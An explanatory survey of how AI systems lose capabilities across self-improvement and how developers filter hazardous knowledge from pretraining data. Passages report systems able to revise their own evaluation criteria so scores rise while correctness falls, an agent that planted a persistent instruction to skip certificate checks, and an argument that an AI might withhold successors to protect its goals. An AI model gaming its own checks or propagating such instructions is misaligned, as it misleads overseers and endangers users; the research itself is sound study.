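The ratchet holds only for the tasks in the acceptance test. As Schmidhuber notes, a program that solves a few recorded tasks can usually solve many others that nobody has tried. The test doesn't cover those, so a modification may remove the ability to solve them without anyone noticing. The list of tested tasks only grows, but the full set of capabilities may not satisfy $C_t \subseteq C_{t+1}$.

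The guarantee also requires much more testing, because retesting everything in each round takes $1+2+\dots+50 = 1{,}275$ tests over 50 rounds, instead of 50. Schmidhuber suggests recording which parts of the program each task uses, so that the system retests only the tasks a change could affect. Another option is to freeze the old code and only add to it, which under certain conditions makes retesting unnecessary. But storage eventually runs out, and the program must then reuse its parts for several tasks. Schmidhuber expects that it will become increasingly hard to add new tasks without forgetting old ones.

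He therefore also proposes a looser test, which allows some forgetting if the total cost falls by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. One version of the cost of a program $s$ is

$$\mathrm{Cost}(s) = L(s) + \alpha \sum_{T}\big[t_s(T) - r(T)\big],$$

where $L(s)$ is the program's length, $t_s(T)$ is the time it takes on task $T$ (or a fixed maximum if it fails), $r(T)$ is the reward for solving $T$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of time against length. Suppose the maximum is 10 seconds. The old program solves A in 4 seconds and B in 9, and fails C. A new program of the same length solves A in 4 seconds and C in 2, but fails B. Each solves two tasks, so with equal rewards only the times differ: 4 + 9 + 10 = 23 seconds for the old program and 4 + 10 + 2 = 16 for the new one. The system accepts the new program and loses B.

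Another variant of PowerPlay accepts a change if the probability of forgetting any earlier solution is below a threshold. This is nearly the weak version of the ratchet, with the threshold in place of $\varepsilon$. However, an engineer sets the threshold in PowerPlay, whereas the ratchet argument assumes that ordinary selection for performance will keep $\varepsilon$ small.

Many self-improvement loops score only the newest task, which does nothing to prevent the loss of older skills. Even on the task being scored, a system can get worse while its score rises. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which acceptance scores increased as correctness, measured externally, declined. They also point out that some systems can revise their own evaluation criteria, so a rising score may reflect only a change in what is measured. A rule that protects old skills is reliable only while the system can't change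 it.

### How small losses compound

Lin and colleagues use a short calculation to show how safety could wear away. If each generation loses 1% of the previous one's safety, 50 generations leave $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, so roughly 40% has gone. The same arithmetic applies to any capability that the acceptance test ignores. If each update has a chance $p$ of destroying it, then

$$P(\text{it survives } n \text{ updates}) = (1-p)^n.$$

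If each update has a 2% chance of removing a capability, the capability has a 36% chance of surviving 50 updates. After 35 updates, it is more likely to have been lost than kept.

The 2% is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that losses are independent and that nothing lost ever comes back. If a missing capability instead has a chance $r$ of returning at each update, the chance that it is present settles at $r/(p+r)$. With $p$ at 2% and $r$ at 6%, that chance is still 75% after thousands of updates.

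The risk also differs from one capability to another. Suppose half of the untested capabilities face no risk because they are close enough to the tested ones, while the other half face a 4% risk per update. The average risk is still 2%, but about 56% survive 50 updates instead of 36%, because the safe half is never lost. Losses may also be linked, as they were in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. This doesn't change the expected number of surviving capabilities, but it makes a lineage more likely to keep nearly all of its untested capabilities or lose many at once.

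So the calculation doesn't predict how much a real system will forget.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) measured these losses in agents built on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The model's weights stayed frozen, and the agents learned by changing the text and code around the model, using one of three methods. ReasoningBank stores a short lesson from each task and later retrieves the most similar one. GEPA rewrites a section of the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every task. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the code that controls the agent.

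Each agent worked through blocks of 50 tasks, one kind at a time, without being told when the kind changed. The tasks included querying databases, operating software on a user's behalf, and running science experiments in a text-based simulation. After each block, the researchers tested the agent on separate examples of every kind, including kinds it had not yet seen. The table shows the change from the agent's starting accuracy in percentage points, averaged over four sequences of blocks.

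| Method | Gain on a task just after training on it | Loss while training on other tasks | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

(The loss column adds two things: how far accuracy fell below the starting level before the agent trained on a task, and how far it fell from its later peak. The columns therefore don't subtract neatly.)

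All three methods improved the agent overall, but it both learned the most and lost the most with GEPA. The largest losses came when two kinds of task looked alike but needed opposite behaviour. In one block, users left out necessary details, so the agent needed to ask for them. In the next, users supplied everything, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. With GEPA, the agent learned to ask in 29.8% of the tests with missing details, up from about 5%, and its accuracy on them rose by 15.5 points. After the second block, it asked in only 11.2% of them, and the accuracy gain had shrunk to 2.5 points.

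Some of the forgetting was visible in the prompt. When one sequence moved from databases to software requests, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice, totalling 3,386 characters, into one section of 1,034 characters. A gain of 4 points on one of the databases then disappeared. In another sequence, GEPA added new sections and kept the old ones word for word, and the agent forgot nothing. The researchers had not asked GEPA to do either.

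Although mixing tasks was the best remedy for forgetting in weights, mixing the order of the four kinds of task in the longest sequence reduced GEPA's final gain from 5.8 points to 0.9. This happened because rules for different tasks kept competing for space in the same prompt.

After two blocks of database work, GEPA's agent was also 6.8 points less accurate on software requests with missing details, which it had not yet trained on. Its prompt now included an instruction to explore the database before answering, so it looked things up when it should have asked the user. This is the kind of untested decline that the compounding calculation assumes. The decline was temporary, and the agent finished its training on those requests 14 points above its starting level.

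Meta-Harness shows that even a narrow acceptance test gives older skills some protection. It kept an edit only if accuracy improved on the current kind of task. In two of the sequences it rejected at least half of the proposed edits, and older skills stayed nearly intact because so little changed. When Chen and colleagues removed the test, the loss on other tasks rose from 0.3 to 3.1 points in one sequence and from 0.5 to 5.5 in the other. But an accepted edit could still do serious damage. In the longest sequence, one replaced the rule about asking for missing details in all three places where the agent had stored it. The share of tests in which the agent asked fell from 60.8% to 8.5%, and accuracy dropped by about 10 points.

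The experiment covered one model and at most 200 training tasks, and it left the model itself unchanged. By the definition used here, the agent regressed while the model kept the capability. Anyone who noticed the loss and had saved the earlier prompt could restore the skill by copying that prompt back.

### Models that write their own training data

Forgetting is harder to undo when a system changes its own weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, and trains on that text, called a self-edit. The researchers improved the self-edits with reinforcement learning, rewarding those that best helped the model answer questions about the passage afterwards. A Qwen model with seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without seeing the passages, and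 47.0% after training on its own self-edits.

The reward depended only on the current passage, so it did not favour retention. Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model a series of passages, let it update itself after each one, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as the updates accumulated, but never collapsed completely.

A second experiment suggests that the model had not run out of capacity. When trained on self-edits for 200 passages in a single run, it answered 43.8% of the questions, only about three percentage points less than when it learned one passage at a time.

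*STABLE* (2025) attributes SEAL's forgetting to the lack of an acceptance test and adds one. It measures how much each self-edit would disturb the model, then rejects or scales down those that would disturb it too much. Zweiger and colleagues instead suggest changing the reward to penalise losses on earlier tasks. Either remedy adds work to an already slow method, which takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate a single self-edit because it has to train a model and then test it.

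### Skill libraries that grow

An agent with a skill library can lose performance even when the library only grows, though it seems better protected because it can add a skill without changing the others. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, ReasoningBank kept adding lessons and never overwrote the old ones. Its accuracy on requests with missing details first rose by 12.5 points, then fell to 4.5 points above its starting level after the block in which users supplied all the details. The useful lessons were all still stored, but in 52% of the tests the agent retrieved a lesson from the wrong block, because the two kinds of request were worded almost identically. A minimum similarity for retrieval would not have helped, since requests resembled those of the other kind as closely as those of their own.

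Even if the tool library $T_t$ in Lin and colleagues' growth formula never loses a tool, the agent's performance can get worse, because a tool is useful only if the agent finds it at the right moment.

Several other works describe the same problem. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises research by Zhang and others on "library drift", in which a library's unlimited growth disrupts retrieval without producing an error message. *SkillOps* (2026) compares accumulated defects in a library to technical debt, meaning shortcuts in programming that make later work harder. Its maintenance system completed 79.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, which was 8.8 percentage points more than the best alternative. The comparison doesn't show how much of that advantage came from maintenance, but it gives developers a practical reason to prune their libraries.

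Editing a skill library can also damage the skills in it. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that contained a working method for calculating bonuses across income bands. A later edit fixed a real failure elsewhere but weakened the calculation. In another case, a series of individually correct repairs left the skill 2,930 words long, with 50 rules, some about particular cells in particular spreadsheets.

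### Skills that depend on one library

Some systems train the model's weights and its skill library together. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, argue that this makes each dependent on the other. In their idealised account, the system keeps whichever library works best with the current model:

$$S_t \in \underset{S \in \mathcal{C}_t}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; J(\theta_t, S),$$

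where $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of candidate libraries and $J(\theta_t, S)$ is the success rate of a model with weights $\theta_t$ using library $S$. They prove that no rewritten library among the candidates can then improve the final model's performance. This follows almost at once from choosing the best candidate. The size of the losses is more informative, and only experiments can show it.

Feng and colleagues tested four training methods on five benchmarks. Without changing the trained models, they had another language model rewrite the skills those models retrieved. The first rewrite kept the meaning but changed the wording, the second left out steps or added irrelevant material, and the third gave wrong advice. The table gives success rates with the original library, with the most damaging of the three rewrites, and with no library.

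| Method and type of task | Original library (%) | Worst rewrite (%) | No library (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, household tasks | 88.8 | 78.6 | 74.5 |
| SkillRL, online shopping | 52.4 | 47.4 | 45.9 |
| ReSkill, science experiments | 50.3 | 39.4 | 34.2 |
| ReSkill, household tasks | 76.9 | 64.3 | 63.3 |
| Evolving-RL, using websites | 25.2 | 20.3 | 15.8 |
| ARISE, mathematics | 87.4 | 80.9 | 75.3 |

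The worst rewrite erased between 52% and 93% of the library's contribution. In three of the six cases, the worst rewrite was the one that changed only the wording. With ReSkill on household tasks, rewording lowered the agent's score by 12.6 points, leaving it barely higher than with no library. Training improved the agents but also made them more sensitive to rewriting in five of the six cases.

The agents lost only part of the benefit of having skills, since they always did at least slightly better with a rewritten library than with none. Most of the ability was in the model's weights. SkillRL's model started out solving 5.2% of the household tasks with a library and later solved 74.5% without one. The experiments don't show whether larger models or larger libraries would be less sensitive to rewriting.

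In a lineage, passing on a skill file may therefore not pass on the whole skill. If the developer replaces the model but keeps the library, or keeps the model but lets the library change, part of the skill may disappear even though nobody deleted anything.

### Model collapse

A lineage can also lose abilities through its training data. If a developer trains each new model only on data generated by the previous one, each generation does worse than the last, until the models are useless. Researchers call this model collapse, and the best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024).

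Rare patterns are the most likely to be lost. Suppose a plot occurs in one of 10,000 stories, and a model produces each plot with a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. When the model writes 10,000 new stories, there is a 37% chance that none of them has this plot. If so, the plot is missing from the next model's training data, and that model can't reproduce it. If the plot survives, it faces a similar risk in the next generation. The chance that it has vanished is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. This is close to the ratchet in reverse, because nothing in the process restores a lost pattern.

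Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that the result depends on discarding the old data. They trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Each generation started from new random weights. In one series, stories written by the previous model replaced the old dataset. In the other, the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, including the originals. Replacing the data made the models steadily worse at predicting stories they hadn't seen, and by the eighth generation the largest model was writing garbled sentences with invented words. When the data accumulated, the models stayed as good as the first or improved slightly.

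For a simplified model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could calculate what happens over $n$ generations. If each dataset replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to $n$. If the data accumulate, its growth is limited by the sum

$$1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its initial size in the first case and at most 1.64 times in the second. The larger quantity of data explains only part of this difference. When the synthetic dataset grows at the same rate but the original data are missing, the error still increases without limit, though much more slowly than in the first case.

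Even when the data accumulated, the error rose slowly in models that generate pictures of faces, though the models didn't collapse. The pictures continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear, so the rare details went first here too.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* is more pessimistic, describing collapse as a problem that persists at larger scales and can be caused by even a small share of synthetic data. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean an error that grows without limit, and they acknowledge that other researchers use it for different kinds of deterioration. A lineage could avoid collapse in Gerstgrasser's sense and still lose a rare skill.

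In practice, a developer can prevent the collapse studied in these language models by keeping the original data and using replay, so that each new generation trains on it again. The training dataset then grows with each generation.

### Two arguments that self-improvement will falter

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI systems will help to build their successors without causing runaway progress. He gives three reasons. Agents are good at optimising one number, such as the error on a test set, but building a leading model means balancing many aims at once. Adding more agents brings diminishing returns. And people will continue to decide who gets the computing power.

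Lambert illustrates the second reason with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share $q$ of a job can be divided among $N$ workers and the rest cannot, the job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-q) + q/N}.$$

If 90% of AI research could be divided among agents, 10,000 agents would make it just under ten times faster, and adding more would barely increase the speed.

The "loss" in his title mostly refers to lost efficiency rather than lost skills, but his first reason does bear on forgetting. He says that most of the difficulty of post-training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. An automated researcher with one target could easily make the model worse in this way.

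A reader commenting on Lambert's essay raises what is probably the strongest objection, that better models will produce better synthetic data, above all in mathematics and programming, and that this could outweigh the growing complexity of the work. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model can generate practically unlimited training material in these subjects without waiting for human judgement. The objection is much weaker for skills such as writing, where no such check exists, and improvement of this kind would do little to preserve them. But even if Lambert is right that progress will be slow, this is compatible with the ratchet, because a lineage can improve slowly without ever losing a skill.

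In Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib questions whether an AI system would choose to improve itself. Nobody has a reliable way to make a more capable system share its maker's goals, so people who build one risk creating a powerful competitor. Salib argues that an AI system that builds a more capable successor runs the same risk and, if it cares about its own goals, has the same reason to hold back.

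The most serious difficulty is that people have this incentive and build more capable systems anyway. Competition pushes them to, and each developer can hope that its own system will turn out well. Competing AI systems might do the same. The argument also requires a system that has its own goals and controls its own development. In the loops described above, engineers write the acceptance test that determines which changes stay, whatever the system might prefer. And a system that declined to build a successor would keep its present capabilities, so Salib's argument gives a reason why capabilities might stop growing, but not why they would be lost.

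His argument is also weaker for modest changes. A system might avoid retraining its weights because its successor could have different goals, but still write itself a new tool, which would be much less likely to alter its goals.

### Why stored code lasts better than weights

Tools fit the ratchet better than skills stored in weights because a new tool is a separate file that leaves the others unchanged, while learning a new skill can alter weights that earlier skills use. Copying alone doesn't explain the difference, since a computer can copy weights as exactly as it copies a program. In the compounding formula, an untouched file has a chance of loss close to zero, and Schmidhuber's frozen code relies on the same property.

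Many agents store skills in files outside the model. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of Voyager, which accumulates executable skills and can combine them without any change to the model's weights. A developer who keeps old versions of the files can recover a single deleted skill in seconds. Reloading an old checkpoint of the weights would also restore the skill, but it would erase everything the model had learned since.

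Harmful instructions can persist in the same way. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second, working agent and its own method of making improvements. Researchers planted tasks involving websites whose security certificates no recognised authority had signed, and the first agent gave the second a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction persisted much as Lin and colleagues would predict for a capability, though it isn't quite one, presumably because nothing in the clean benchmark penalised it.

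Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* that skills stored as code silently decay when the outside services and software packages they rely on change. A tool that sends email through a particular service may stop working when the service changes its interface, even though the tool's own code is unchanged. A later model can often repair such a tool, but only if somebody notices that it is broken.

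The protection also depends on adding to the library without changing old entries, but revising them often gives better performance. *SkillFlow* found that the strongest libraries usually consisted of one or a few skills that the agent revised repeatedly, while long lists of narrow skills did worse. Each revision can lose something, as GEPA's condensed database advice shows. A revision could accidentally remove a dangerous tool that doesn't raise the score, whereas a library that only grows would keep the tool until somebody deleted it.

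## Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Developers can prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill by keeping the relevant text out of its pre-training data, which researchers call data filtering. This avoids the difficulty of removing the skill once it is in the model's weights, where it has no separate file to delete. A developer who filters data chooses one capability to leave out and tries to keep the rest, whereas a specialised model loses whatever its one job doesn't need.

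### The steps of a filtering pipeline

The developer first defines what counts as hazardous, and the boundary can be somewhat arbitrary. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their definition included symptoms, drugs and virology but left out psychiatry, epidemiology and childcare.

A program then checks every document. Pre-training data can run to hundreds of millions of documents, so it makes sense to start with a keyword search, which takes very little compute. Documents with suspicious words go on to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a text is to be hazardous. The program removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold, or keeps it but masks the hazardous words so that the model being trained doesn't learn to produce them.

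The developer trains one model from scratch on the filtered text and an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered text, to measure the filter's effect. The developer then tests both models on the hazardous knowledge and on closely related harmless knowledge, such as ordinary biology, where a filter that removes too much does the most damage. Researchers often test for hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge but isn't dangerous itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

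### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that 50 documents in a collection of 1,000 are hazardous, and that a classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1. The developer might find the following:

| Remove documents scoring above | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 1 | 151 |

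Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 raises recall from 50% to 98% but cuts precision from 83% to about 25%.

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a lost harmless document. If it is $k$ times worse, the developer wants to minimise

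$$\text{cost}(t) = k\,M(t) + H(t),$$

where $M(t)$ is the number of hazardous documents missed at threshold $t$, and $H(t)$ is the number of harmless ones lost. The costs of the three thresholds are $25k+5$, $10k+40$ and $k+151$. The threshold of 0.9 is best if $k$ is below about 2.3, and 0.1 is best if $k$ is above about 12.3.

This calculation treats documents as independent, which probably understates the value of high recall. If 40 documents explain the same fact and the filter catches 39, the model may still learn the fact from the last one. The problem gets worse with scale, since at the lowest threshold the filter misses one document in every thousand, which would be 400,000 documents in a collection of 400 million.

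### Deep Ignorance

The most thorough public test of filtering out whole documents comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a separate stage with more scientific and instructional text. They aimed to keep out knowledge related to biological threats, as measured by the biology part of WMDP.

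The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted subjects, then made a blocklist of the 6,178 terms that were much more typical of those papers than of general biology. They flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. On a test set with expert labels, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Precision fell to 44% when the test included ordinary web pages, so more than half of the flagged documents were harmless.

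The strong version of the filter removed every suspicious document, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed suspicious documents to a classifier and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The classifier's threshold was 0.0105, so the filter removed any suspicious document that the classifier gave at least about a 1% chance of being hazardous. With a threshold of 0.5 in both stages, the filter would have removed only about 1% of documents in the main stage and 2% in the final stage.

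| Filter | Threat questions, options shown (%) | Threat questions, options hidden (%) | Average of general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Filtering lowered the model's score to about chance when it rated each answer separately without seeing the full set of options, but it still scored roughly ten points above chance when it could see them all. Some of that margin may come from test-taking skill. On the original WMDP questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain in the other 868.

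Filtering did little damage to the general scores. The weak filter even seems to have improved the model, but nearly all of that gain came from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is unlikely to mean much.

A low score might also mean that the model had the knowledge but was unfamiliar with the format, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered and unfiltered models extra practice on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, leaving out any on the unwanted subjects. Both models gained about two points and the gap stayed the same, so the filtered model appears to lack the knowledge.

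Filtering was also cheap. Even with the classifier in both stages, it added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

### Comparison with safeguards added after training

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains small added modules to scramble a model's internal processing of hazardous text without changing how it processes other text. In some models they combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke unwanted answers and then trains the model not to give them.

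Filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well in ordinary use. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on the threat questions when the answer options were visible, and filtering gave lower scores when they were hidden. Circuit breaking also held up better against prompts containing worked examples.

The difference appeared with further training. Ordinary encyclopaedia text, unrelated to biological threats, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on material about the unwanted subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training did. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

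They also tried to go beyond filtering by adding false information about biological threats to the final stage of training, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to pick out plausible answers.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

In the same month, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. It compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, from simple lists of names to a large language model with written instructions. The large model was the most accurate on artificial test documents, but running it on the whole dataset would have taken too much computation, so Anthropic used a much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, that was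 nearly as accurate.

Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each dataset. At the chosen filter threshold of 0.939, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Scores in prose, code, general knowledge and natural science did not drop significantly. Results in mathematics were noisier. Anthropic describes the models only as medium-sized and does not state what share of the data the filter removed.

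A fall of 2.9 points sounds tiny, but the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance to begin with. One can express the effect as the share of above-chance performance that the filter removed:

$$1 - \frac{a_{\text{filtered}} - 25}{a_{\text{unfiltered}} - 25},$$

where $a$ is accuracy in per cent. For Anthropic's models this is 33%. The same formula gives 42% for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* and 50% for the weak one when the options were visible. The comparison is rough, since the questions and models differed, but the two studies are closer than their raw scores suggest. Neither removed more than half of what the model could do on a test with visible options.

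One of Anthropic's results gives developers a reason to be careful about how they test their filters. Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that combined the small model and the large one, and it slightly raised the score on harmful questions instead of lowering it. The large model had done best on the artificial documents, but these may have been too unlike real web pages to show how well it would filter real data.

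### Filtering single words

Hazardous information can appear in otherwise harmless documents. An article on hydroponic farming may mention foodborne illness in a single clause, and a document-level filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents in their educational web text contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

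They therefore filtered individual tokens. Ordinary training adds up the model's errors on every token of a text. With a mask, the loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_k m_k \log q(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}),$$

where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the actual token $x_k$, and $m_k$ is 0 if the filter has flagged that token and 1 otherwise. A flagged token adds nothing to the loss, so training never pushes the model to produce it. In the milder version, called loss masking, the model still sees the flagged tokens when it predicts the ones that follow. In the stricter version, called removal, a meaningless placeholder takes their place.

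Labelling tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features with recognisable meanings. They picked out about 600 features connected with medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a classifier with 224 million weights, which was small enough to run on the whole dataset.

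The main comparison of thresholds used models with 521 million weights and filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Among models that were equally bad at medicine, the token-filtered ones were better at biology than the document-filtered ones. With 1.8 billion weights, both types of model scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss outside medicine and biology, though token filtering slightly reduced biology scores.

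The difference was clearer in written answers. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described symptoms and how long they last, while the model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat.

A model may not need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions. The token-filtered model refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model and answered ordinary questions as usual, but the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Apparently a model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. But it can't make fine distinctions within the subject it lacks, for example between neurology and infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach it to refuse one and discuss the other.

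### How the effect changes with scale

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}$ is the computation needed to train an ordinary model to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown grew with model size, and for the largest models it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

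A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model only about 84 times smaller, because the researchers increased the amount of text in proportion to the number of weights, so the computation grew with the square of the model's size. With this slowdown, the 1.8-billion-weight model did about as well on medical text as an ordinary model with about 21 million weights. After document filtering, it did about as well as one with 330 million.

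The trend is encouraging, but it has only been shown in models far smaller than commercial ones. Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from stray phrases in English documents.

Label quality also matters a lot. Their best classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens, and when they added a few more errors at random, the slowdown shrank sharply. A lower threshold, which removes more text, can compensate for a poor classifier because a large model can still learn the harmless material from what is left. However, models trained on less text do somewhat worse at everything. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

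### Filtered models that developers have released

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone can download. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained them on trillions of tokens of text and filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model with closed weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how people might misuse the models, adds that the company cut several biology datasets by roughly half.

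OpenAI also retrained the larger model for harmful purposes, to see what an attacker might achieve. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even then the model did not reach the company's "High" level of biological, chemical or cyber risk. This is reassuring about the model but is little evidence that the filter helped, because OpenAI did not publish results for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The model might have stayed below the threshold without the filter.

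Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained about this lack of detail in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She said that the large companies could certainly afford to filter, but that outsiders can't tell whether they do because the companies keep their pre-training secret for competitive and copyright reasons.

A clearer case is Evo 2, a biological model that reads and writes DNA sequences the way a language model reads and writes text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026) describes the model. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, it was trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA. The data included sequences from humans, plants, bacteria and the viruses that infect bacteria. The developers left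 out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* says this was done to reduce misuse, but mentions only the excluded viruses that infect humans.

The omission seems to have worked as intended. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 does poorly on the excluded viruses and no better than chance on some tasks. Researchers have still been able to use the model to design new viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also removed sequences unique to viruses. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes filtering as the standard precaution for genome models and notes that little is known about its robustness.

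The hazard is probably easier to define for a genome model than for a language model. Databases usually record whether a virus infects eukaryotes, but developers have no comparable label for deciding which paragraphs of a virology textbook to leave out.

### Knowledge from outside the weights

Filtering keeps information out of the weights, but a user can still put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the relevant scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even when the prompt contained the answer, so the two methods complement each other. However, none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

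A fair test of whether a model has lost a capability would allow tools such as a search engine. If the missing facts are easy to look up, a filtered model with web access may still have the capability, even though its weights lack the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the model adds little danger, because a person could use the search engine directly. This is fair for single facts but less convincing for a job that requires finding, understanding and combining many sources, because an untrained person has no expert reader to help. They also point out that the weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could filter its model and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted researcher is using it.

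### Working it out from general science

A capable model might also reconstruct missing knowledge from what it has learned. Hinton and colleagues' small network recognised most handwritten threes without having seen one, and a model that has learned chemistry and biology well may be able to infer some of what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies text about a subject, while some of the text that most improves a capability may not mention the subject.

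The experiments so far can't show how serious this is. *Deep Ignorance* used models too weak to reason through a hard scientific problem, and WMDP mostly tests recall of facts. Precise details that appear in only a few documents should be the hardest to infer, which O'Brien and colleagues think is why filtering works well for scientific knowledge.

They contrast it with filtering aimed at toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers have found that models trained without such text are sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. A model can be rude without knowing any rare facts, so removing examples of rudeness doesn't prevent it and may make the model worse at recognising what it should avoid. Filtering therefore seems better suited to removing capabilities than to changing how a model tends to behave.

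Rathi and Radford offer a further reply to the worry that a model could infer the missing material. A model that has to work out a dangerous answer step by step will write out much of its reasoning, giving monitoring software more to detect. But this helps only if the developer runs the model, because nobody monitors a copy that a stranger runs on their own computer.

### What restoration costs

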